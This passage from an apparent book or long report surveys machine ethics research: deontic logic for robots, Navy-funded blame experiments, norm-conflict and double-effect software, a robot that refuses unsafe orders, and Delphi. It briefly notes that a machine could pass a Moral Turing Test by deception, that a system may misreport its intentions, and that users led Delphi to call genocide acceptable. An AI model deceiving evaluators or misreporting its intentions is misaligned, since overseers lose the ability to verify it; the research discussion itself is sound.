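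Under this method, human overseers first choose an ethical code. Programmers translate it into logical formulas and add general truths about time and action, along with local facts such as the floor plan of a hospital. Before each significant action, the robot must find a proof that the code permits it. If the robot cannot determine whether the action is permitted, it stops and consults people. Bringsjord and colleagues preferred proofs to trials because a robot may pass every trial and still fail later. They left the choice between ethical theories to the overseers.

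In their example, two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. The best outcome is that the life support stays on and the drug arrives on time. The researchers asked which of four codes guaranteed this outcome, assuming the robots meet their obligations.

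| What the code requires | Does it guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|
| The first robot must switch off the life support | No |
| The second robot must not delay the drug | No |
| The first robot must switch off the life support, and the second must delay the drug | No |
| The first robot must keep the life support on, and the second must not delay the drug | Yes |

The code that protects only the patient in pain fails because it does not stop the first robot from switching off the life support. The answer is unsurprising because only one code rules out both harmful acts, and the researchers ranked the outcomes by hand. A proof of this kind shows that a robot will follow its code if its information is correct, but not that the code is good. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a 2012 paper from a laboratory at Tufts University, added that faulty perception can make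 a robot behave unethically, because its ethical reasoning then starts from false inputs.

Bringsjord and colleagues also saw a difficulty with human colleagues who neglect their duties, and illustrated it with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Suppose that Jones, a surgeon, ought to operate on a patient. If he operates, he ought to tell the patient beforehand. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to say that he will. Jones does not operate. Writing O for "it ought to be that", s for the surgery and t for telling the patient, this gives four statements:

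O(s); O(s → t); not-s → O(not-t); not-s.

In standard deontic logic, O(s) and O(s → t) imply O(t), so Jones ought to tell the patient. But since he does not operate, O(not-t) also follows, so he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both, although the situation is possible. A robot that reasoned this way could end up with contradictory instructions whenever a colleague failed to do their part. Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt other deontic logics that avoid the problem. They conceded that their method was useless where people could not formulate a code.

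By the time of the call, Bello and Bringsjord were worried about that kind of case. Their paper *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013) argues that a machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts of free will, of what a person is, and of who can act morally or deserves moral concern. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of any of these, and Bello and Bringsjord saw no agreement coming. They therefore did not expect anyone to build a machine that always did the right thing under some general ethical theory and could also explain itself in terms people understood. They tentatively proposed studying folk concepts, the everyday ideas behind people's moral intuitions, and how those ideas depend on the way the human mind works. They asked machine ethicists to accept constraints consistent with evidence about human moral cognition. They also wanted to replace the rational actors that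 philosophers often assume with computational models of the mind.

As a case study, they modelled people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They started from an earlier program for mindreading, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, and added a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant. They hypothesised that the interaction of the two explained much of the variation in people's answers. This first attempt covered only one case, so it supports their approach only modestly.

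### Does the argument work?

The premise that a moral machine needs a concept of free will is too strong for simple robots. The Andersons' Nao robot could decide when to remind a patient about her medicine without one. But their advice program, MedEthEx, needed someone to say whether a patient had refused treatment freely, and a robot that judged this itself would need some idea of free choice. So the premise is more convincing for machines that judge people than for machines that act on facts people supply.

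The step from philosophical disagreement to folk concepts is harder to defend. Ordinary people disagree too, which is why Bello and Bringsjord had variation to explain. Even where people agree, they may be wrong. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, proposed avoiding intuitions altogether. They derived ethical principles from the formal conditions an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent, and argued that a system built this way need not deal with conflicting intuitions. They were criticizing the Andersons, who relied on ethicists' intuitions, but the criticism applies at least as well to the public's. Bello and Bringsjord could answer that this approach also rests on one disputed theory of ethics, so it does not escape the philosophical disagreement they started from.

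Folk concepts may also be too loose to control a machine. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that existing approaches to programming ethical AI produce interpretations of moral requirements that are too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable. The rules of the intensive care unit risk being too strict. If the robot medic instead used an everyday concept such as "unnecessary suffering", it might stretch the concept to cover almost any decision about traction.

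The argument is strongest when it concerns how a robot explains its actions. If the robot drives past the injured Marine, his comrades will want to know what it had noticed, what it was trying to do and whether it could have done otherwise. They will understand its answer only if it uses these concepts roughly as they do. Psychologists can find out how people use them, so descriptive evidence is the right kind for this purpose.

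Bello's interest in blame fits this narrower argument. According to EUCog, he told the conference that robots need a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices. His slide on the subject, which he credited to Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, connects blame with beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations, negligence and what might otherwise have happened. A robot with such a model could anticipate the comrades' anger, but it would still need some other basis for deciding whether the anger was justified.

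### The award

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, led the winning team, with Malle as a co-principal investigator. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the team included Bringsjord, his postdoctoral researcher Naveen Govindarajulu, and Mei Si, an expert in computer models of emotion. Tucker listed Yale and Georgetown among the universities receiving money. The team's members there were Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher at Yale, and John Mikhail of Georgetown, both of whom Rensselaer described as consultants.

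The award almost certainly came from Bello's 2012 call, although the project's page at Tufts University dates it to 2014. The project is not on the Department of Defense's list of MURI projects for fiscal year 2014, and the amount matches the ceiling for Bello's topic, an average of $1.5 million a year for five years. The Department of Defense (2013) announced the results of the competition for that call on 31 May 2013. If the team was among the winners, Bello was defending a programme the Pentagon had already chosen to fund when he gave his talk that October.

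That announcement covered 15 awards worth $105 million, an average of $7 million each, so the sum for moral cognition was ordinary for the scheme. A team studying ocean noise could have received just as much. The size of the award therefore does not show that the Pentagon was enthusiastic about moral cognition, though Arkin had taken his own small grant as a possible sign that it lacked enthusiasm.

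In *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), a press release, Scheutz described moral competence as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. This gave the team a manageable subject, but it differed somewhat from Bello's request, which focused on situations where the rules don't settle what to do and people may disagree. Brown University (2014) acknowledged the more basic difficulty that scientists had not agreed on what constitutes morality in humans. Malle's laboratory was to work on that problem before the team modelled the results and built them into a robot.

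Bello was more cautious when he spoke to Defense One than in his slides. He said that self-driving cars were already legal in several US states while researchers were still catching up with the ethical and legal questions. He said "we do not want to be caught similarly flat-footed" in a military setting where lives are at stake. Even an unarmed robot might have to decide whom to evacuate or treat first. He again expected the main uses to be in rescue and medicine, but added that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table".

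Noel Sharkey, the critic of Arkin's work, told Tucker that the project would not produce a moral robot, because moral agency requires understanding others and knowing what it means to suffer. He thought that scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example, but he would be deeply troubled if the military extended such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill. The grant did not firmly rule this out, because it funded basic research rather than a specified product, and a program that can assess harm to a casualty might also help a weapon assess harm to a bystander.

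### The programme officer's influence

Bello had helped develop the research, argued for it in public and managed the competition that funded it. As topic chief, he could influence the competition before reviewers saw any full proposals. The call's rules had topic chiefs assess white papers, tell applicants informally whether to continue, and occasionally suggest changes to a team. Applicants could still submit a full proposal against this advice.

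Other people limited this influence. According to the Department of Defense's *FY11 MURI Press Release*, a panel of experts reviewed the 2011 proposals on merit. The 2013 round probably worked in much the same way. But the 332 white papers submitted in 2011 led to only 113 full proposals. Some applicants may have dropped out for their own reasons, though early advice from topic chiefs probably decided many cases.

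Bringsjord, one of the funded investigators, was Bello's co-author. Their 2006 paper named the RAIR Lab, the laboratory that received Rensselaer's share of the work. An online index of philosophy papers added their later paper on 1 October 2012, eight days before the white papers were due. None of this was hidden, and nothing in these documents suggests that anyone acted improperly. So few people worked on computational models of moral reasoning that an official who knew enough to write the topic would probably have known some of the applicants.

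Bello and Bringsjord's paper, the call and the conference talk make much the same case, and the paper and the call share an interest in the self, responsibility and cognitive architectures. Because they largely record one person's view, they are not three independent signs of growing support for studying moral cognition. The award shows that the Navy let an official who thought rule-based systems were inadequate define a topic, and that a team made a proposal good enough to fund. It does not show that the Navy as an institution had reached the same conclusion about rule-based systems.

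An official with such a clear view can also steer a field. The call welcomed other approaches, but its description treated strict rules mainly as a baseline, so it would have offered little encouragement to a team that believed robots should simply follow a well-written code. Still, someone without Bello's background might never have thought of bringing logicians and psychologists together, and a panel drawn from either discipline might not have suggested it.

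Bringsjord, a member of the winning team, still planned to translate moral theory into logic, despite the emphasis on psychology. Every decision a robot made would go through a very fast ethical check, and difficult ones would trigger slower reasoning in logics designed for the purpose. His laboratory described a robot that must help all injured soldiers but finds two and has only one health pack. The robot should not freeze and help neither, a failure similar to that of Winfield's robot, which could not settle on which of two others to save from a hole. A logician can rule out that failure without consulting a psychologist. Malle's experiments would be more useful for predicting how the soldier left without the health pack, or his friends, would judge the robot.

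## What the Navy's moral competence project found and built

In the Navy-funded project, Malle's laboratory studied how people make moral judgements, Bringsjord's group worked on logic, and Scheutz's group wrote software for robots. The project's experiments suggest that people judge robots much as they judge other people, with some small differences in blame that did not always replicate. The software could settle conflicts between norms, test an act against an old moral principle and refuse an order, but mostly in separate programs and simple settings.

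In a 2014 interview with Kevin Stacey for Brown's news site, Malle called it "a grave mistake" to think of human moral competence as a single thing, and thought it just as mistaken to hope for a single moral module in a robot. His account of moral competence was close to Scheutz's, but it also included the ability to notice when other people break norms and to justify or apologise for one's own behaviour.

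### How people assign blame

Malle already had a theory of one of these abilities. In 2014 he published "A theory of blame" with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, which describes the questions people ask before they blame someone.

Suppose a hospital patient falls out of bed at night because the rail is down. On Malle's account, people first ask whether anyone caused the fall. If the night nurse did, they ask whether she meant to. If she did, they consider her reasons, since a good reason can reduce or remove the blame. If the fall was an accident, they ask whether she had the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. A nurse who was resuscitating someone in the next room had the obligation but not the capacity, so people will blame her less than one who was asleep.

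Fiery Cushman had measured in experiments how much beliefs, desires and outcomes each contribute to blame. Malle's theory adds an order in which people look for this information. The order helps a programmer because the answer to each question determines which fact the software needs next. The theory does not supply the norms, so a program based on it would already need to include them, such as the norm that bed rails should be up at night.

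In 2014 Malle's laboratory was starting to formalise the theory so that software could use it. It was also collecting moral words from thesauruses, systems of basic English and everyday conversation, and working out how they fit into a hierarchy that a computer could store efficiently.

### One miner or four

To compare people's judgements of humans and robots, the team moved the trolley problem to a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. A repairman, or in other versions "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner who is working there and can't hear it coming.

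*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected a robot, more strongly than a man, to sacrifice one miner to save others, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the man, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

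The difference lay largely in how people judged the man. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, a later study that reviews this work, reports that people blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost as much for refraining as for acting. This result is weaker than the claim that people want robots to be utilitarians.

In 2016 the team tested whether the robot's appearance mattered. Malle and Scheutz worked with the design researcher Jodi Forlizzi on *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, which illustrated the story with a drawing of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI system. The text describing the two robots was identical. Participants rated blame on a slider from none to the most possible. The table gives the average ratings from the first and third of three experiments.

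| Experiment and agent | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for letting four die |
|---|---|---|
| First: human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First: mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only: human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only: robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with picture: human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with picture: mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI system in roughly the same pattern as they blamed the human. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save many, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

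The evidence for this is fairly weak. In the first experiment, with 633 participants, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant. The contrast between the human and the mechanical robot also disappeared when the story described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not replicate the contrast, as people blamed every agent more for acting. In the third, with 423 participants, the published p-value (the chance of so large a difference if there were no real effect) for the text-only comparison is 0.031, but this matches the accompanying statistic only in a one-sided test. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05, and for the comparison with pictures it was 0.08.

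Malle and Scheutz reported the failed replication in detail. They also acknowledged that the difference in judgements of wrongness found in the 2015 experiments rarely appeared in their later work. Takanori Komatsu found no difference either when he asked people whether humans and robots had acted wrongly in such a dilemma.

The first of these experiments also bears on Paul Bello's question about which robots people would trust. Participants rated agents on trustworthiness, reliability, intelligence and likeability, and gave higher ratings to those that diverted the train. They rated even the human higher for diverting it, although they also blamed the human more. A robot designed to attract as little blame as possible might therefore not be the one people most want to work with.

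Other researchers' results make it even harder to give designers a single rule. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the choice was whom to rescue rather than whether to act. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent victim than when it saved two people who were at fault for the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Apparently people do not always want robots to save the largest number.

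A University of Helsinki team found that people considered the decisions of humanoid robots less ethically sound than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot, according to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*. In the mine, however, people had treated the humanoid robot much like the man. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports the conclusion, from more than 80 experiments, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. But when Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people about cases from driving, medicine and the military, blame depended on who had violated a norm, whether human or machine. A designer who needs to know how people will react to a particular robot would do best to test it in the situation where it will work.

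### A child in the blast zone

Bello had wanted discussion of moral machines to move away from targeting, but a grant from the Office of Naval Research also paid for a study of a missile strike. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) borrowed its scenario from the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to kill terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

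In the first of three studies, 26% of participants thought it wrong for the pilot to cancel and 15% thought it wrong for him to launch. For the two machines, 20% objected to cancelling and 28% to launching. After adjustment for overall differences between the agents and between the decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, on a scale of 100, and the machines received 7.2 points less. The adjustment makes these two figures equal and opposite. In the unadjusted ratings, the machines received about the same blame for either decision.

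The study began with 720 people, but the researchers excluded everyone whose explanations denied that a machine could be a moral agent. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI system and 51% of those who read about the drone. Malle and colleagues noted that most of the excluded people gave the machine little or no blame, so including them would mainly have lowered the machine's average blame rating. However, they excluded nobody for doubting that a pilot can be a moral agent. The study therefore compares how people in general judged a pilot with how people willing to blame a drone judged a drone. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how they regard military authority.

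Malle and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference. People might think a human has a stronger duty to launch than a machine does, or they might accept different justifications from each. In the second and third studies (549 and 556 participants), the researchers asked participants what the agent should do before revealing what it did. Participants considered launching about equally obligatory for the AI system, the drone and the pilot, with averages between 80% and 83%. This result counts against the claim in the 2015 paper's subtitle that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots.

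The second explanation draws on the part of Malle's theory about reasons. A pilot who launches can point to the commanders' approval, and one who cancels has gone against it, but people may see a machine as further outside the chain of command. To test this, researchers told some participants in the third study that the pilot had checked with his commanders and received full authority to decide. Participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but the gap was only 8.5 points for the pilot with full authority. This change was in the predicted direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. When researchers removed most references to the drone as "autonomous", the difference between drone and pilot also shrank and was no longer significant.

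The study supports the modest, sensible advice that a team giving a machine a morally significant job should make clear who has authority over the machine. Most participants wanted the strike to go ahead despite the risk to the child, but this finding is no reason to launch the missile. A weapon built to satisfy them would fire whether or not they were right.

### Norms that depend on the setting

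Blame depends on norms, and most norms apply only in certain places. For example, people may shout on a beach but not in a library, except in an emergency such as a fire. Scheutz's Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Lab at Tufts lists several papers from 2015 to 2019 on how people store such norms and how a machine could learn them.

The researchers asked people which actions were allowed, expected or forbidden in everyday settings. Malle, Scheutz and Joseph Austerweil suggested that people hold norms in networks, so that recognising a library brings to mind a cluster of norms about quiet, food and borrowing. Vasanth Sarathy, a member of Scheutz's group, then worked with them on a program that learns norms from people's answers. Because people disagree and some answers are missing, the program keeps a range of confidence for each norm instead of a single probability. The range is narrow if hundreds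 of people agree that visitors should be quiet in a library, and wide if only a few have answered and they disagree. A wide range could prompt the robot to ask someone before acting.

Here the content of a robot's norms, including their faults, came directly from evidence about ordinary people. If most people in the sample thought visitors should ignore a homeless man asleep in the reading room, the program would learn that as a norm.

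### When norms conflict

A robot with many norms sometimes cannot obey them all, and standard deontic logic can then imply that it ought to do everything. Scheutz and Daniel Kasenberg let the robot break some norms but penalized it for doing so.

In Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, each norm is a formula about what should hold over time, with a weight for its importance. "Always keep the rooms clean" has a weight of 1, "do not talk to people while they are speaking" 5, "do not get damaged" 200, and "do not injure people or allow them to be injured" 40,000. At each step, the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it and pays its weight. Later violations count slightly less, so the total cost is

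cost = the sum, over every time step t, of 0.99^t × (the weights of the norms suspended at step t).

The software knows how likely each event is, works out the expected cost of the available plans, and picks the cheapest.

Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a simulated home with two rooms. There is broken glass on the floor of one room. The glass will damage the robot if it cleans it up, and will injure the person who lives there if she walks in. She is in the other room, talking on the phone. Kasenberg and Scheutz give these costs:

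| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass, even for one step | (1 × 1) + (40,000 × 0.125) | 5,001 |
| Vacuum up the glass | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Warn her, then leave the glass | (5 × 0.99 × 0.8) + 1/(1 − 0.99) | 103.96 |

The 0.125 is the chance that a person changes rooms in any one step. In the last row, 0.8 is the chance that she is still on the phone one step later, when the robot reaches her. The final term is the penalty for leaving the floor dirty forever. A norm of weight 1, suspended at every step, adds a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which sums to 100. The robot therefore interrupts the call. In a version where it cannot warn her, it vacuums up the glass despite the damage.

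This behaviour is sensible, and the robot could justify it by naming the norms it weighed. But it depends on numbers that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose by hand. If cleaning had a weight of 3 instead of 1, warning her and leaving the glass would carry a penalty of about 304, and the robot would damage itself to clean the floor. The experiments on blame and norms could in principle have supplied the weights, but Kasenberg and Scheutz did not use them for this or compare the robot's choices with what people would want. The Andersons had given up fixed weights in their medical program, so it is not clear that realistic weights exist.

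The method also slows down as norms are added. With four norms, the robot must consider 16 combinations of keeping and suspending them at each step, and with twenty it would have to consider over a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledged this and suggested finding ways to consider only the relevant norms. They also assumed that the robot knows the probability of every event in advance. They said it was debatable whether a future wrong should count for less than a present one.

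Their paper acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation and a Navy grant. The Navy grant came from the same scheme as the one that funded the missile study, but has a different number. The Tufts laboratory lists the paper among the moral competence project's publications, so the project's results did not all come from a single award.

### The switch and the push, in logic

At Rensselaer, Bringsjord and Naveen Govindarajulu took up the doctrine of double effect, a principle about acts that do both good and harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal language that can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An act passes if it meets four conditions:

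- it is not forbidden in itself;
- the good it does outweighs the harm by more than a set amount;
- the agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the harm is not a means of achieving the good.

They tested the program on the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, in which acting saves two people and kills one. Each death counts as −1 and the required margin is 0.5. Acting has a net benefit of 1 in both versions, so both acts pass on this measure.

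Only the last condition separates the cases. The program tests whether the one person's death is a means by deleting every statement that mentions him and working out what would happen without him. In the switch case, the trolley still turns onto the side track and the two people survive, so his death is a side effect and the act is permissible. In the push case, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die, so his death is a means and the act is impermissible.

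Checking the last condition took about half a second for the switch and a tenth of that for the push. Simulating the events took up to about another second. That is quick for this kind of logic but slow for a car, which covers 14 metres in a second at 50 kilometres an hour. Each scenario contained fewer than 40 formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admitted that their test for whether something is used as a means was imperfect. They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do in other circumstances. The program also treated the facts as certain. *Strength Factors* (2017) extended this family of logics to uncertain beliefs. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) described the use of these logics for weakness of will and virtue ethics,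 and sketched ways to automate the proofs.

Intentions are a harder problem. In the trolley simulation, the programmers told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and its intention to do so followed in the logic. A real robot would have to reveal its intentions, because they can determine whether an act satisfies the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagined two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other satisfies the doctrine. They concluded that nobody could verify a system if they could see only its input data and its actions. Asking the system to state its intentions would work only if it reported them accurately.

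Psychology influenced this program, mostly through work that predated the project. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defended the doctrine of double effect partly by arguing that people use it. They cited experiments by Cushman and colleagues from 2006 and a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues from 2007, in which participants' choices followed the doctrine whatever their ethical views. John Mikhail, the Georgetown consultant to the project, had written one of the first careful treatments of the doctrine.

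They also cited the mine experiments as evidence that designers need a rigorous model, but the formulas don't reflect what those experiments found, because they don't distinguish between humans and robots. The doctrine also permits using the switch without requiring it, so a robot that did nothing would not violate the doctrine, although Malle's participants might well blame the robot. The project's evidence fits the push case better. When Scheutz and Malle tested a dilemma in which one person's death was the means of saving others, people judged the sacrifice more wrong and more blameworthy than doing nothing, whether a robot or a human made it.

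### A robot that says no

*Teaching robots right from wrong* had promised an architecture that would let a robot override its planned actions on moral grounds. Scheutz's group already had a suitable base, DIARC, a software framework that connects a robot's perception, language, planning and movement. In a 2015 paper titled "Sorry, I can't do that", Gordon Briggs and Scheutz used it for a robot that can refuse an instruction.

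When someone gives the robot an order, the software checks whether the robot knows how to carry it out, is physically able to, and can do so now, given its other goals. It also checks whether the person has the standing to give the order and whether the robot can carry it out without breaking a norm. If any check fails, the robot declines and uses the failed check as the explanation.

In one demonstration, a person told a small Nao robot on a table to walk forward. The robot detected the edge and refused because there was nothing ahead to support it. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked forward. In another, someone told the robot to switch off its obstacle detection, and it refused because he did not have the authority.

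If Haidt is right, the robot's explanations are accurate in a way that people's often aren't, because the check it names is the one that stopped it. In the table demonstration, however, the robot accepted the promise without knowing whether it was true, so someone who wanted to break the robot could have lied. A person would consider who was making the promise, and perhaps whether they had kept their last one.

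Refusal also affects the person giving the order. In experiments published in 2014, Briggs and Scheutz studied how people respond when a robot protests or shows distress, and whether its appearance makes a difference. A robot medic would have to object sometimes to be useful as a check on bad orders, but objecting too readily could slow an evacuation.

### What the team had promised

The project's plan was much more ambitious than any of these programs. The Tufts HRI Lab described an "unprecedented hierarchy" of reasoning systems. The fastest would only flag a situation as ethically charged, using methods inspired by Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* The next would combine deduction with analogy, and the higher ones would reason more slowly in richer logics. The robot would understand questions in English about ethics and answer with proofs and arguments. The project would end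 with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically while conditions changed and values conflicted.

Parts of the planned work exist. The double-effect program does the kind of slow, expressive reasoning that the plan placed near the top of the hierarchy, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord made its proof software public, which partly fulfils the promise of open-source tools. The refusing robot could understand simple spoken orders and explain itself. But the laboratory's publication list, which runs to 2019, includes no title about the complete hierarchy or the final demonstrations. The laboratory also posted videos of its robots, so some demonstrations may never have become papers.

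The parts would not have been easy to combine. Kasenberg and Scheutz's software compares the penalties of different plans, whereas Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proves that an act is permissible. A robot that ran both would need another rule for cases in which the doctrine forbids the plan with the lowest penalty. For example, with a weight of 40,000 on human injury, the first program might select a plan that pushes one person to save two, and the second would reject it.

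The software drew unevenly on the psychological research. Sarathy's learning program used people's reports of context-specific norms. Briggs and Scheutz used a model of blame in software that generates a robot's speech, so that the robot could avoid sounding accusatory. "You left the door open" may be a simple report, but a listener who had a duty to close the door will probably hear a criticism. The answers to Malle's questions about obligation and capacity predict when a factual remark will give offence.

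The experiments with the mine and the missile strike described how people would react to a robot's decision, but did not change how any of these programs decided. They may have been the more useful part of the project for the Navy, whose sailors and Marines would have to work with any such robot. But participants recruited online to read a short story may respond differently from a crew that has worked with a robot for six months.

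In the last papers on the list, the group moved towards subjects that trolley problems leave out. In 2019 Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote about engineering virtuous machines, and Sarathy, Thomas Arnold and Scheutz wrote about consent when people and robots interact. Consent can make a forbidden act permissible, so a robot that had learned never to touch a patient's leg would need to recognise when she had agreed to have it put in traction.

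### Passing for human

Arnold and Scheutz argued in 2016 that the Moral Turing Test was the wrong standard for judging whether a moral machine works. The test rewards imitation, so a machine could pass by deception, giving humanlike answers without sound reasoning behind them. Like the test's inventors, they thought human behaviour might be too low a target. In the missile study, Malle and colleagues wrote that moral machines should meet the highest ethical demands even if people do not always meet them.

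Arnold and Scheutz preferred verification, in which designers build the machine's reasoning so that others can inspect it and check, before anyone relies on the machine, that it will reliably produce acceptable actions. This suits programs like those from Tufts and Rensselaer, whose norms and proofs can be read, but it helps less in deciding what counts as acceptable. The team's own planned evaluation relied heavily on people's reactions, which a robot could win by talking persuasively. Malle intended to ask whether people found a robot's judgements trustworthy and its explanations convincing, and whether they would put their loved ones in its care.

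Language models have made the objection more pressing. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people compared moral evaluations written by a language model with ones written by humans. They rated the model's evaluations as better on almost every measure. They could also identify which were the model's at a rate above chance, so it failed the test, possibly because its answers were too good. Under Arnold and Scheutz's standard, neither the high ratings nor the failure would settle whether anyone should trust the model with a decision. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's double-effect check would not settle it either, unless someone could establish the model's intentions without relying on its own account of them.

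## DARPA's programmes on moral common sense, medical triage and ethical benchmarks

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for early, risky research for the US military. One of its former directors estimated that 85 to 90% of its projects fail, according to The New Republic. Two of its recent programmes concern machines and ethics. The In the Moment programme aims to match a computer's decisions to those of an individual medic, and ASIMOV aims to measure how ethically difficult a weapon's task is and how ready the weapon is to perform it.

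Delphi, which came before both, is a language model that predicts people's moral judgements. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built it, and it tested how much moral common sense a machine could learn from examples alone. It was not a DARPA programme, and whether DARPA helped fund it is unconfirmed.

### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

Paul Bello wanted robots to have moral common sense and expected it to come from modelling how people think. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network on descriptions of everyday situations paired with people's verdicts, until it could predict the verdicts on new situations. The network labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

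*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi's training data, a collection of 1.7 million judgements called the Commonsense Norm Bank. It combines four existing collections, one of which supplied nearly nine-tenths of the total. The people who made the judgements were mostly educated, white Americans doing small paid tasks online. They made fewer than 1.7 million judgements, because software generated more from the ones they gave. For example, it used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to generate the claim that protecting them is rude, along with an answer rejecting that claim.

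Online workers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers to 1,000 test questions that were not in its training data. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored 60.2%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5%. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on the same kind of questions, answered by the same sort of people. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when the researchers put examples in its prompt, but GPT-4 was tested without any, and its score doesn't indicate how today's models would do.

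Delphi scored 86.9% after training on one in a thousand of the Norm Bank's examples, compared with 93.2% on a similar measure after training on all of them. Much of its performance therefore probably came from the underlying language model, or from how easy most of the questions were.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which produced 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those that identified people by wealth or class. Disagreement fell to 0.2% when the researchers wrote that people "should have" each right. The original wording can state what people are owed or describe how the world treats them, so some of the apparent prejudice may have come from Delphi reading a normative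 claim as a descriptive one. But Delphi still rejected some rights for homeless people and North Koreans when the statements said "should have".

Its knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It correctly predicted that a kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it predicted that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find this offensive.

### Allen's criticism and the reply

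The Allen Institute put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Users soon found that it labelled mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, and that they could get it to label genocide as acceptable. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and then a form that users had to accept before submitting a query.

Colin Allen (no relation to the institute) and the philosopher Brett Karlan criticised the project in *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, published by the Carnegie Council. They found that Delphi did not object to spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. They thought the researchers should have foreseen such problems, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began posting racist and sexist messages. They also accused the Delphi team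 of dismissing top-down design without mentioning two decades of argument that neither it nor bottom-up design is enough alone.

Allen repeated this in a Carnegie Council podcast, in which his co-author Wendell Wallach mistakenly credited Delphi to OpenAI. Allen said the team had "completely failed to consider" the hybrid designs that he had recommended since 2000. He had also asked Delphi about releasing a system that gives moral verdicts to the public, and easily got the answer that this was unacceptable. That answer is weak evidence, because people could lead Delphi to almost any verdict.

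*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises the more basic objection that even a perfect Delphi would only reproduce the answers one would get by polling the population that supplied its data. Better data would remove the silly answers about potatoes but not this limit. Delphi also gives a single verdict where people disagree, whereas the Navy-funded program that learned norms from people's answers tracked how uncertain each norm was.

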